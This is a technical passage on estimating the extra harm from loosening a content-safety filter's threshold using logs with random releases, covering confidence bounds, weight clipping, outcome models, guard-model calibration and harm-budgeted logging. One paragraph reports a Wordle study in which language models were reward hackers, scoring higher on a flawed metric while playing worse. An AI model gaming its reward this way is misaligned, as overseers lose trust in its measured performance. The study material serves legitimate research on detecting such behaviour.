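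The empirical-likelihood interval comes from *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019). It includes every value that some plausible distribution of weights and outcomes could have produced, including distributions with an outcome that the log doesn't contain. The paper compared methods on 2,400 intervals from 40 public datasets, all with nominal 95% coverage. Empirical-likelihood intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time, and normal intervals 91.2%. Exact binomial intervals, computed from weighted outcomes divided by the largest weight, contained it 99.6% of the time but were typically 2.9 times as wide as the empirical-likelihood intervals.

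Empirical likelihood's guarantee holds only for large samples, although this comparison makes it look like the best choice. When a log contains no harmful releases, the method's upper bound is 134 harmful exchanges. If the band held 135, such a log would occur about 26% of the time, so the bound would be wrong far more often than the nominal 5%. The method's good average over 40 datasets gives little reassurance about logs with no observed harm.

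Bootstrap intervals are popular for a similar reason. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), strict bounds can require so much data that researchers in fields such as robotics accept approximate ones. Bootstrap intervals are a poor choice for a safety filter because the approximation fails when the logs look safest, with few or no harmful cases recorded.

If release probabilities vary across the band, an operator who has seen no harmful release can still calculate a valid bound from the lowest probability. If the lowest is 0.5%, the bound is about 600 harmful exchanges. Under the noisy threshold it would be about 10 million, far more than the 10,000 exchanges in the band, so that log provides no useful limit on the harm.

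Operators often respond to an inconclusive result by extending the log and checking again. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that this invalidates ordinary intervals, because the length of the log then depends on what it contained. Suppose an operator collects a log like the one in the running example every month and wants to show that fewer than 100 harmful exchanges a month fall in the band. The operator recalculates the exact bound each month for a year and stops as soon as it drops below 100. If the true number is exactly 100, the chance of wrongly stopping during the year is about 12%, not 5%. Confidence sequences, which Waudby-Smith and colleagues develop for off-policy evaluation, hold at all sample sizes at once. They are wider than ordinary intervals, but the operator can check them as often as necessary. The exact bound is still valid if the operator fixes the length of the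 log in advance.

### Effective sample size can hide the problem

Analysts often judge an importance-weighted estimate by its effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Zenati and colleagues recommend rejecting an estimate when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is less than 1% of the number of rows, a rule they take from the statistician Art Owen.

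In the running example, about 9.99 million exchanges score below 0.80 and have a weight of 1. Another 100 exchanges in the band were released and have a weight of 100, and the 9,900 that stayed blocked have a weight of 0. (The few exchanges scored 0.90 or above also have a weight of 0 and hardly change the result.) The weights sum to 10 million and their squares to 10.99 million, so

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(10{,}000{,}000)^2}{10{,}990{,}000}\approx 9.1\text{ million}$$

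The effective sample size is 91% of the log, which passes the test easily, but the estimate of additional harm is based on about one harmful release. Low-scoring exchanges dominate the effective sample size even though both thresholds treat them identically. If the operator added another 10 million harmless, low-scoring exchanges, the effective sample size would rise to about 19 million and the harm estimate would be no better.

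Restricting the calculation to the band gives $n_{\text{eff}}=(10{,}000)^2/1{,}000{,}000=100$, the number of releases there. This fairly measures how well the operator knows the band as a whole, but it ignores outcomes. The useful version for harm replaces each $w_i$ with $w_i y_i$. When all the weights are equal, this gives the number of harmful releases, which is one on average here. An operator should report that count and the lowest release probability in the band beside every harm estimate. If the count is zero, the upper bound matters more than the estimate.

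A low effective sample size means that the new policy often does things the old one rarely did, whether those things are good or bad. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an experiment with a small language model that plays the word game Wordle. Some versions of the model were reward hackers, which scored higher on a flawed measure of success but played worse by a better measure. The effective sample size, as a share of the log, was 0.00 for every confirmed hacker tested this way. For the best of the honestly improved versions it was 0.03, which was still below the study's limit for a reliable estimate.

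### Choosing the best-looking threshold

An operator can evaluate any number of thresholds from one log with random releases, so they may be tempted to try them all and pick the best.

Suppose the operator compares ten thresholds from 0.81 to 0.90 and chooses the loosest with an estimated additional harm of zero. If the harmful exchanges are spread evenly, each step of 0.01 adds ten of them, and the filter releases none of those ten with probability $0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$. The operator keeps loosening until the first harmful release appears. The estimated harm at the chosen threshold is then zero in every log, because that is how the operator chose it. The true additional harm averages

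$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}10\times 0.904^{\,j}\approx 60$$

harmful exchanges. Each of the ten estimates is unbiased on its own, but the selected one is always too low unless the operator stays at 0.80. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In the Wordle experiment, one apparent reward hacker passed the certification test and then failed a replication, and the author withdrew it as a case of the same error.

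Choosing by a confidence bound instead of the estimate gives less of an advantage to options whose estimates are high by chance. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) selects policies by a lower bound on their reward. Karampatziakis and colleagues trained policies to maximize such a bound and compared them with policies from a standard method, under seven ways of collecting the data. In six of the seven, the policies trained on the bound did significantly better on more datasets than they did worse. But an ordinary 95% bound is only guaranteed to have 95% coverage for a policy fixed in advance, and that guarantee is lost when the policy is chosen because it scored best among many.

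A simultaneous interval corrects for this by making all the bounds hold at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With ten thresholds, each bound may fail only 0.5% of the time, and the exact bound after no harmful releases rises from 298 to 527. With 100 thresholds it is 756. The bound rises slowly as thresholds are added, but it was already loose before the correction.

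*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a less conservative correction when the candidate thresholds have a natural order. For each threshold, the operator tests the hypothesis that its harm exceeds a chosen limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few harmful releases if the harm were at the limit, and the operator certifies thresholds whose p-values are small enough. With fixed-sequence testing, the operator chooses an order before looking at the outcomes, tests each threshold at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The chance of certifying even one threshold whose harm exceeds the limit is then at most 5%.

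For a filter, the operator can test thresholds from strictest to loosest, since harm can only increase as the threshold loosens. Suppose the operator will accept at most 300 additional harmful exchanges. As long as no harmful release has appeared, the p-value is $0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$, so the operator certifies 0.81 and tests 0.82 next. After one harmful release, the p-value rises to about 0.20 and testing stops. The Bonferroni correction would certify nothing, because it requires p-values below 0.005.

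The operator tests the same sequence of thresholds as in the careless search and may end up at the same one, but can claim only with 95% confidence that the harm is at most 300, not that it is zero. If the limit were 200, even a log without harmful releases would give a p-value of 0.13, and the procedure would certify no change. The operator may use the same data to choose any threshold in the certified set, such as the one with the fewest wrongful blocks.

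Rules with many adjustable parts, such as separate thresholds for different groups of users, have no such order. One solution is to choose a rule on one half of the log and test it on the other, but in the running example each half has a 61% chance of containing no harmful release from the band. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the full dataset for both choosing and testing. It calculates a confidence bound for each candidate, adds random noise to the bounds and the cutoff, and keeps a small number of candidates that pass. The noise limits any single row's influence on the selection, so the selected rules can't be fitted too closely to accidents in the data. The final bounds then need to correct only for the few candidates kept and for each row's remaining influence. If none passes, the method keeps the existing policy.

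Cho and colleagues tested the method on data from a technology company that wanted to send text messages only to users who would respond to them. Using about 13,000 observations, they compared 2,949 threshold rules to find one that would retain more users without raising costs too much. Their method found an acceptable rule up to four times as often as the alternatives, including data splitting and the Bonferroni correction.

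In that experiment, each user had a 50% chance of either treatment. The added noise grows at least in proportion to the largest possible weight, so at a release probability of 1% it would be at least 50 times as large. The method also requires that changing any one row barely affects the choice. In a safety-filter log with few harmful cases, a single row may be the only evidence of harm, and a method that barely responds to that row can't reject a dangerous threshold because of it.

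## Bias from clipping, normalizing and outcome models

Most of the variance in an inverse-propensity estimate comes from a few rarely released cases with large weights. Analysts can limit the influence of those cases or rely partly on a model's predicted outcomes. Both approaches reduce variance but add some bias. In a safety filter's log, the cases with the largest weights are usually those the filter scored as most dangerous, so the bias often makes a looser threshold look safer than it is.

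### Clipping large weights

Clipping sets a limit $R$ and gives a weight of zero to every case whose weight reaches it:

$$\bar w_i=\begin{cases}w_i & \text{if } w_i<R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Harm is never negative, so deleting released cases can only lower the estimate. Underestimating harm is dangerous because it makes the new system look safer than it is, whereas underestimating clicks or revenue is a cautious error because it makes the system look worse.

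Bottou and colleagues got consistent results at Bing by setting $R$ to the fifth largest weight in the data, although they acknowledge that in theory the analyst should choose $R$ before seeing the data. The same rule would fail in the running example. With a uniform release probability of 1%, all of the roughly 100 released exchanges in the band have a weight of 100, so the fifth largest weight is also 100 and the rule deletes every one of them. The estimated additional harm is then zero in every log. A variant called capping reduces large weights to $R$ instead of deleting them. With a cap of 10, each harmful release would count 10 times instead of 100, and the estimate would average 10 harmful exchanges.

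Judged by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, clipping seems to work much better with the noisy threshold, whose release probabilities fall steeply across the band. Suppose the analyst deletes every release that scored 0.85 or higher, where the weights start at 161. If the 100 harmful exchanges are evenly spread, the standard error falls from about 3,700 to about 36, and the estimate averages 50, half the true number. The mean squared error is much lower, but it penalizes an underestimate of harm no more than an overestimate, and the clipped estimate omits any harm in the higher-scoring half of the band.

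### An interval in two parts

Bottou and colleagues correct for this by adding back the most that the deleted region could contain. Let $\hat Y$ be the clipped estimate and $\hat W$ the average clipped weight. Unclipped weights average 1 when overlap holds, so $1-\hat W$ estimates the share of the target policy's cases that clipping removed. If every outcome lies between 0 and $M$, then with high probability the true value $Y^*$ satisfies

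$$\hat Y-\varepsilon\;\le\;Y^*\;\le\;\hat Y+\varepsilon+M\,(1-\hat W+\xi)$$

The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ allow for sampling error and shrink as the log grows. Bottou and colleagues call the range from $\hat Y-\varepsilon$ to $\hat Y+\varepsilon$ the outer interval, and the extra allowance $M(1-\hat W+\xi)$ the inner interval. A wide outer interval means the sample is too small, so the operator should keep collecting data in the same way. If the inner interval is wide, the filter has released too few of the cases that matter, so the operator should change how it randomizes.

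For the noisy threshold clipped at 0.85, a normal 95% outer interval extends about 70 harmful exchanges to either side of the estimate. The inner interval is 5,000 wide, because half the band is missing and every exchange in the missing half could be harmful. The operator can count these exchanges directly from their scores, without estimating $\hat W$. As with the worst-case bounds for a fixed threshold, a longer log wouldn't narrow the inner interval. To narrow it, the operator has to release more cases above 0.85. With a uniform 1% release and no clipping, nothing is missing and all the uncertainty is in the outer interval, so a longer log would narrow it.

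The inner interval also grows with $M$. An operator who measures damage in dollars and doesn't know the maximum cost of a single release has no upper bound on the harm in the deleted region.

### Self-normalized weights

The weights in a log rarely add up to the number of cases they represent. In Manapat's example, the weights of six payments added up to 11. A self-normalized estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

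$$\hat H_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Within the band, and with a uniform release probability, the normalized estimate is the share of released exchanges that did harm, which the analyst multiplies by 10,000 to get a count. Normalizing removes the error that arises when the filter happens to release 110 exchanges instead of 100. For wrongful blocks avoided, the standard error falls from about 990 to about 100. For harm, it stays at about 100 because it depends on whether the filter released zero, one or two harmful exchanges.

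The method fails when part of the band has no releases. Suppose the operator considers scores above 0.85 too risky and releases 2% of the exchanges between 0.80 and 0.85, but none above. Of the 100 harmful exchanges, 30 are in the lower half of the band and 70 in the upper half. The ordinary inverse-propensity estimate averages 30, because the upper half adds nothing to it. The self-normalized estimate applies the 0.6% harm rate among the releases to all 10,000 exchanges and averages about 60. It is closer to the true count of 100 only because it gives the upper half the same harm rate as the lower half, which nobody has checked and is probably wrong. An analyst who normalizes over the whole log instead of the band gives the upper half the harm rate of average traffic, which is even lower.

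Bottou and colleagues warn that normalizing gives wrong results when the logging policy leaves some regions poorly explored. Normalizing also hides missing coverage, because it makes the average weight 1 whatever the log contains. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the expected average weight before normalizing is 1 minus the share of the target policy's decisions that the logging policy could never have made. In this example, the weights in the band average about 0.5, so about half the band is missing. An analyst should therefore check the average weight before normalizing.

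### A softer limit for heavy tails

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose an estimator for data in which a few weighted outcomes are extremely large:

$$\hat H_{\text{LSE}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda w_i y_i}\Big),\qquad \lambda<0$$

As a weighted outcome $w_iy_i$ grows, its exponential approaches zero, so increasing an already large value hardly changes the result. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary inverse-propensity estimate. The main theorems assume that the average of $(w_iy_i)^{1+\epsilon}$ is bounded for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. This assumption is weak because it allows infinite variance when $\epsilon$ is below 1.

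In a simulation with 10,000 runs of 1,000 observations each, the estimator's mean squared error was 0.67 for the heavier-tailed of two outcomes. The error was above 133 with either truncated or self-normalized weights. The next-best estimator, which takes a logarithm of each weighted outcome separately, had an error of 0.78.

More than half of the remaining 0.67 came from bias. Behnamnia and colleagues prove that their estimator is too low on average. In another simulation, with a true mean of 1, the estimator averaged about 0.84 whether the sample had 10 observations or 10,000. The bias disappears only if the analyst moves $\lambda$ towards zero as the sample grows. One setting they analyse, for outcomes with finite variance, is $\lambda=-1/\sqrt n$.

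For the 10,000 exchanges in the band, that setting gives $\lambda=-0.01$. With a uniform release probability of 1%, each harmful release then counts about 63 times instead of 100, since $(1-e^{-1})/0.01\approx 63$. The estimate is 0, 63 or 126 where the ordinary one is 0, 100 or 200. The variance is smaller only because the method multiplies every possible result by about 0.63. The new estimator would make a real difference with the noisy threshold, because no harmful release could count more than about 100 times, but it would underestimate harm at high scores for the same reason that a cap does.

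### Outcome models and the doubly robust estimator

An outcome model predicts the chance of harm, $\hat m(x)$, from the features of a case. The simplest way to use one, the direct method, is to add up its predictions for every case that the target policy would release. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the released cases to correct them:

$$\hat H_{\text{DR}}(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{s_i<t\}\Big[\hat m(x_i)+\frac{A_i}{e(x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

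If overlap holds, the estimate is right on average when either the model or the propensities are correct. An operator who sets the release probabilities knows them exactly, so even a poor model causes no bias if the analyst fitted it on other data. The model is then used to reduce variance. Bottou and colleagues use an equivalent formula for advertising, where a model can predict much of the variation in clicks.

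Rare harms leave much less room for improvement. With the cases held fixed, the variance of the estimated count in the band is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{band}}\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}\,\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\big)^2$$

If the model correctly predicts a 1% chance of harm for every exchange in the band, the standard error falls from 99.5 to 99.0. If a far better model picks out 200 exchanges, gives each a 40% chance of harm, and 80 of them are harmful, the standard error is still about 82. Unless the model predicted harm with near certainty, a harmful release produces a large prediction error, which the estimator multiplies by 100.

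The outcome model doesn't prevent estimates of zero either. If it predicts a 1% chance of harm for every exchange and the filter releases exactly 100 exchanges, none of them harmful, the predictions add up to 100 harmful exchanges and the correction subtracts all 100, so the estimate is zero.

Where the filter never releases anything, $A_i$ is always zero, so the correction disappears and only $\hat m(x_i)$ is left. Tamano (2025) writes in *DOLCE* that model error on the decisions missing from the log determines the bias of the doubly robust estimator. Suppose a model trained on exchanges below the fixed threshold of 0.80 predicts 3.5 harms per 1,000 in the band. The doubly robust estimate of the additional harm is then 35, when the truth is 100. Because the estimate uses no large weights, its standard error will be small, and the analyst may well trust it more than a noisy estimate that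 is right on average.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested this weakness by training policies on logs from which they had removed unlikely actions. The doubly robust method was among the best when its model could use all the input features. As they took features away, every method that depended on the model's predictions performed substantially worse.

### The filter's own score as the model

A filter's scores could serve as an outcome model if they were calibrated, meaning that 85 in 100 cases scored 0.85 were harmful. The operator could then estimate the number of harmful exchanges in the band by adding up the scores, without random releases. In the running example, this sum would predict about 8,500 harmful exchanges instead of 100. The operator would first have to recalibrate the scores, and evidence on existing classifiers suggests that this is difficult.

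Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average error was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses, and several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. Models that classified well could still be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts it caught with the share of its flags that were correct). Some of the harmful requests in a real filter's band will be jailbreak prompts.

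An average calibration error can also hide a large error on benign items, which matters most here because 99% of exchanges in the band are benign. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards and six general-purpose language models on about 200 items from each of seven test sets. The guards were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.13 on test sets that didn't overlap with their known training data, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But one general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, while OLMo-2-7B had 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on benign ones. A filter with Llama's pattern would greatly exaggerate the harm in the band.

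Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing a model's log-odds by a single number, fitted to labelled examples. It reduced the calibration error of Hu's general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The labelled examples, however, were about half harmful, and production traffic is nothing like that. To convert a score $s$ from balanced data to traffic in which a share $\pi$ is harmful, the operator has to rescale the odds:

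$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A perfectly calibrated score of 0.85 on balanced data becomes a 0.56% chance of harm if one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, and 5.4% if one in 100 is. Among 10,000 exchanges with that score, about 56 would be harmful in the first case and about 540 in the second. The operator rarely knows $\pi$ well enough to distinguish these two cases. The conversion also assumes that harmful and benign production traffic resemble the harmful and benign test items. The labels in these test sets describe the text, while the operator may want to know what happened after release.

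The operator could recalibrate on production outcomes instead. With a fixed threshold, outcomes are observed only for scores below 0.80, so the calibration curve for the band would again be an extrapolation. Random releases also provide outcomes within the band, but the curve would then depend on about one harmful release, and the score would add little to the inverse-propensity estimate.

### When the log has no releases at all

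*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), compares how different sciences deal with missing or thin overlap. Where overlap is missing, as with a fixed threshold, the data determine only a range of possible values. Where it is thin, estimates can still converge on the true value, but perhaps slowly. The noisy threshold meets the survey's condition for strong overlap because its weights for a target of 0.90 have an upper limit, but that limit is about 3.5 million, so meeting the condition gives an operator little reassurance.

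Sachdeva and colleagues give the exact bias of the inverse-propensity estimator when overlap is missing. If $U(x)$ is the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in case $x$, then

$$\text{Bias}=-\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big]$$

The estimator in effect assigns an outcome of zero to every missing decision, so it misses all 100 harmful exchanges in the band when the threshold is fixed.

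Zero is a cautious guess for clicks, where it is the worst possible outcome, but not for harm, where it is the best. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, which made zero the best reward but didn't change which policy was best. Policies trained with the inverse-propensity estimator did much worse after the shift. The paper also gives an example in which a good policy has an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the logging policy could never have made 60% of the bad policy's decisions, the two policies can get the same estimate, even with unlimited data.

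Sachdeva and colleagues compare remedies and prefer one that considers only policies whose share of decisions missing from the log stays below a limit $\kappa$. The method needs no outcome model and did consistently well in their tests on image classification and credit-card data. This limit is wrong for a safety filter, though, because it ignores how much harm the missing decisions involve. Moving the threshold to 0.90 leaves only 0.1% of the traffic uncovered by the log, so the change would pass almost any limit, but that 0.1% may contain most of the harm the filter is meant to stop.

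Tamano lists safety constraints among the causes of missing overlap and tries to address the problem using earlier contexts. For example, a filter may block every request scored 0.85, but users who sent similar requests last week may have sent some this week that scored 0.75 and were allowed. Given last week's context, both decisions are possible this week, so the method calculates weights from that earlier context. It assumes that the outcome model's error doesn't depend on the current request once the earlier context and the decision are known. This assumption is hard to defend for a filter, because the current request distinguishes harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

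### Bounds from a limit on how fast harm changes

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace the model's prediction with a range. Like Koo and colleagues, they limit how fast the average outcome $\mu$ can change, here by a chosen rate $L$ as the features change:

$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is a distance between cases. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the average outcome of a case $x$ that the filter always blocks then lies between

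$$\max\Big(0,\;\max_j\big[\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Big(1,\;\min_j\big[\hat\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the cases in the region that the filter releases. Averaging the lower and upper limits gives bounds for the whole blocked region. Khan and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, these become the tightest bounds the assumption allows.

In the running example, let the distance be the difference in score, and suppose the log shows a harm rate of 0.005 just below the fixed threshold of 0.80. The bounds on the number of harmful exchanges in the band are then as follows:

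| Largest change in harm rate per 0.01 of score | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.002 | 6 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 550 |
| no limit | 0 | 10,000 |

Even the loosest of these limits cuts the worst case by a factor of 18. If the operator also assumes that the harm rate never falls as the score rises, which Khan and colleagues also consider, every lower bound rises to 50, and a limit of 0.001 gives a range of 50 to 100. The table treats the harm rate at 0.80 as known. If the operator estimated it from 20 harms in 4,000 exchanges, a change of one standard error in that estimate would move each upper bound by about 11.

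Khan and colleagues tested the method on a changed threshold, using an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page during which the site chose articles at random. They simulated a log in which users below a cutoff of 0.5 on one feature saw only the more promising articles. They estimated the click rate for lower cutoffs, under which some of these users would see any article. A model's predictions alone overestimated this rate. With $L=1$, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case range. For larger values of $L$, they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the fully random data.

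A safety filter is a harder case than news articles because its developers train the classifier to separate harmful from harmless cases. The better the classifier does this, the more abruptly the harm rate rises with the score. A sensible operator puts the threshold near the start of that rise, so the steepest part is likely to be in the region that the filter blocks. Suppose the rate rose by 0.0005 per 0.01 of score just below the threshold. An operator who used this slope as the limit would conclude that the band holds between 25 and 75 harmful exchanges. But if the rate stays at 0.005 up to a score of 0.88 and then jumps to 0.03, the band holds 100, and the log below 0.80 looks the same. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the logged region provides only a minimum for $L$, and that outcomes may be much less smooth elsewhere.

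If distance is measured between texts, a limit on how fast harm changes would have to be very loose, because changing one word in a command may make it delete a production database instead of a test database. The average harm rate probably changes more smoothly with the score, because many different cases share each score.

Khan and colleagues suggest working out how smooth the outcome would have to be to justify the decision, rather than committing to one value of $L$. An operator who considers one harmful release as bad as 50 wrongful blocks can accept up to about 196 harmful exchanges in the band. The upper bound stays below that number as long as the harm rate rises by less than about 0.003 per 0.01 of score. That limit is almost six times the slope just below the threshold, which leaves a reasonable margin for a gradual rise but none for a sudden one.

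## Gathering evidence where the log is thin

If the log can't support a good enough estimate, the operator has to collect more evidence by releasing more blocked cases, generating the withheld responses without sending them, paying people to label cases, or deliberately attacking the filter. Releasing blocked cases is the only method that can measure harm that appears after release, and the only one that exposes anyone to that harm.

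### Spending a harm budget

Suppose the operator will accept an expected number $C$ of harmful releases and wants the most precise estimate of the harm in the band. Divide the band into narrow ranges of score. Range $j$ holds $N_j$ exchanges, a share $r_j$ of them would do harm, and the filter releases each with probability $e_j$. The variance of the estimated count and the expected number of harmful releases are

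$$\mathrm{Var}=\sum_j N_j r_j\,\frac{1-e_j}{e_j},\qquad C=\sum_j N_j r_j\,e_j$$

To minimize the first while holding the second fixed, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget and set the derivative with respect to each $e_j$ to zero:

$$-\frac{N_j r_j}{e_j^2}+\lambda N_j r_j=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

The best release probability is the same at every score because the harm rate cancels. Releasing exchanges with higher scores causes more harm on average, but their contribution to the variance rises in the same proportion.

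The best release probability is $C$, the budget for expected harmful releases, divided by the number of harmful exchanges in the band. With a budget of one and 100 harmful exchanges in the band, this is 1%, as in the running example. No other release curve gives a more precise estimate for the same expected harm.

The operator needs a rough idea of how many harmful exchanges the band contains, but not where in the band they lie. If the band held 300, a 1% rule would release three of them on average. A cautious operator can start with a lower probability and raise it in steps, as long as the log records the probability used for each case.

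The operator can also avoid harm by not releasing cases that can't affect the comparison. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The old policy takes them with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%, and the new one with 10%, 40% and 50%. The third action doesn't affect the difference between the policies, so an experiment to measure that difference shouldn't collect data on it. For a filter, this means releasing nothing scored 0.90 or above.

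### When reviews are the scarce resource

Some harms come to light only when a reviewer investigates a released case. If reviewers can investigate $B$ cases, the limit is $\sum_j N_j e_j=B$, and the same calculation gives

$$-\frac{N_j r_j}{e_j^2}+\lambda N_j=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_j=\sqrt{\frac{r_j}{\lambda}}$$

The best release probability now rises with the square root of the harm rate. This is called Neyman allocation, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it in the same way for a fixed number of labels. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) extends it to samples with unequal costs, for database queries where some records take longer to reach. For the filter, if releasing a case in range $j$ costs $c_j$, the best probability is proportional to $\sqrt{r_j/c_j}$. This reduces to the square-root rule when each case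 costs one review, and to the constant rule when the cost equals the expected harm.

Suppose the lower half of the band holds 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges and the upper half holds 90. The harm rate is nine times as high in the upper half, so the square-root rule releases exchanges there three times as often. The table compares three rules that each release 100 exchanges on average:

| Rule | Release at 0.80 to 0.85 | Release at 0.85 to 0.90 | Expected harmful releases | Standard error |
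|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | 99.5 |
| Square root | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.4 | 89 |
| Falling | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6 | 136 |

The square-root rule gives the most precise estimate for 100 reviews but releases 40% more harm than the constant rule. If the operator scales both sloping rules to one expected harmful release, each has a standard error of about 105, compared with 99.5 for the constant rule, so a gentle slope adds little error. The noisy threshold did so badly because its release probabilities fall by a factor of more than a million across the band.

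Stripe's release curve falls as the score rises, although Manapat describes the budget as an amount of fraud, for which a constant probability would give the best estimate of total fraud above the threshold. The curve makes more sense if the aim is to count the good payments that the filter blocks, which is what the businesses were complaining about. Replacing $r_j$ with $1-r_j$ in the variance, and keeping fraud as the cost, gives

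$$e_j\propto\sqrt{\frac{1-r_j}{r_j}}$$

If 50% of the payments just above the threshold and 99% of those at the top are fraudulent, this curve falls by a factor of ten. Manapat's own reason is the uncertainty near the threshold, which matters for training a model and for testing small changes.

The falling rule in the table is almost the same as the one this formula gives for the safety filter. It would worsen the estimate of harm and improve the estimate of wrongful blocks, which the operator can already make accurate to about 1% by subtraction. The operator may still want a falling rule because the highest-scoring cases could do the most damage, but should expect to know less about those cases.

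Douglas and colleagues find a similar square root when a logging policy chooses among many actions, such as songs to recommend. The most precise logging policy takes each action with a probability proportional to the target policy's probability times the square root of the action's average reward. They prove that this policy also earns at least as much reward as the target policy, so a recommender can gain precision without losing reward. If the outcome is harm instead of reward, the same theorem implies that the most precise logging policy does at least as much harm as the target. When the target is a fixed rule, such as "release everything below 0.90", the most precise policy is the target itself.

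The square-root rule also requires harm rates that the operator doesn't have. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy predictions in their place inflates the variance, and they recommend shrinking the predictions towards their average. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) fits a smooth curve instead of choosing a separate labelling probability for every case, because noisy estimates make those separate probabilities unstable.

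### Logging under an average-cost constraint

Companies often collect exploratory data by following their production policy most of the time and acting at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, show that this can produce less exploration than the company's accepted level of risk allows. They require the logging policy's expected reward to be at least a set share of the production policy's, whatever the true rewards are. Within that limit, they make the least likely action as likely as possible, which keeps the largest importance weight small.

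Their example has three actions, which the production policy takes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Each action must keep at least 80% of its probability. The method first multiplies each probability by 0.8, giving 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. It then adds the remaining 0.2 to the least likely actions until they are level, giving 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Under the same requirement, the usual mixture with random choice would give the rarest action only 0.205. The largest possible weight is therefore about 3.8, compared with 4.9 for the mixture.

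If earlier data narrow down what the rewards could be, the logging policy can differ more from the production policy. Zhu and Kveton tested this version on random problems with 100 actions and on images of handwritten digits. It always satisfied the constraint and gave narrower confidence intervals than the usual mixture. On the digits, its intervals were only slightly wider than those of an unconstrained design, which could violate the constraint by a large margin.

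A filter gains much less from this method because it has two actions, and inside the band the production policy always takes the same one. If the logging policy must keep 99% of the production policy's reward, both the new method and the usual mixture release exactly 1% of cases. The two methods differ only if the operator already knows something about the harm rates.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the logging policy that minimizes variance while keeping expected cost within a chosen multiple of the target policy's. In their experiments, the limit was the target policy's own expected cost. In a simulated grid world with up to 27,000 states, their logging policy incurred about 15% less cost per run than the target policy, while a method that ignored safety incurred about 60% more. Their policy needed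 a total cost of only 425 to match the accuracy the target policy achieved at 1,000. On five simulated robot tasks, the saving in total cost ranged from 25.4% to 57.5%.

These savings depend on the reward and the cost being different quantities, so that the logging policy can avoid high-cost actions that reveal little. In a filter, the harm that the operator wants to measure is also the cost, and the constant rule already gives the best possible tradeoff between measuring harm and allowing it. Limiting the logging policy to the target's level of harm would also be useless, because a target threshold of 0.90 releases the whole band, and the logging policy could then release all 100 harmful exchanges. The operator would need a fixed cap on harm instead. Chen and colleagues warn that a fixed cap can be impossible to meet in general, but a filter can always meet one by blocking more.

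Even a fixed cap on average harm is a poor safeguard against catastrophes. Suppose one exchange in the band would do 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary harmful one. Releasing it with a probability of 1% adds the equivalent of 100 ordinary harms to the expected total, which a cap of 200 could allow. The exchange would be blocked in 99 logs out of 100, but in the other it would do 50 times as much damage as the cap allows. An average is a sensible guide for Stripe, whose losses consist of many small frauds and come out close to the expected total, but it is much less useful when a single event can do irreversible damage.

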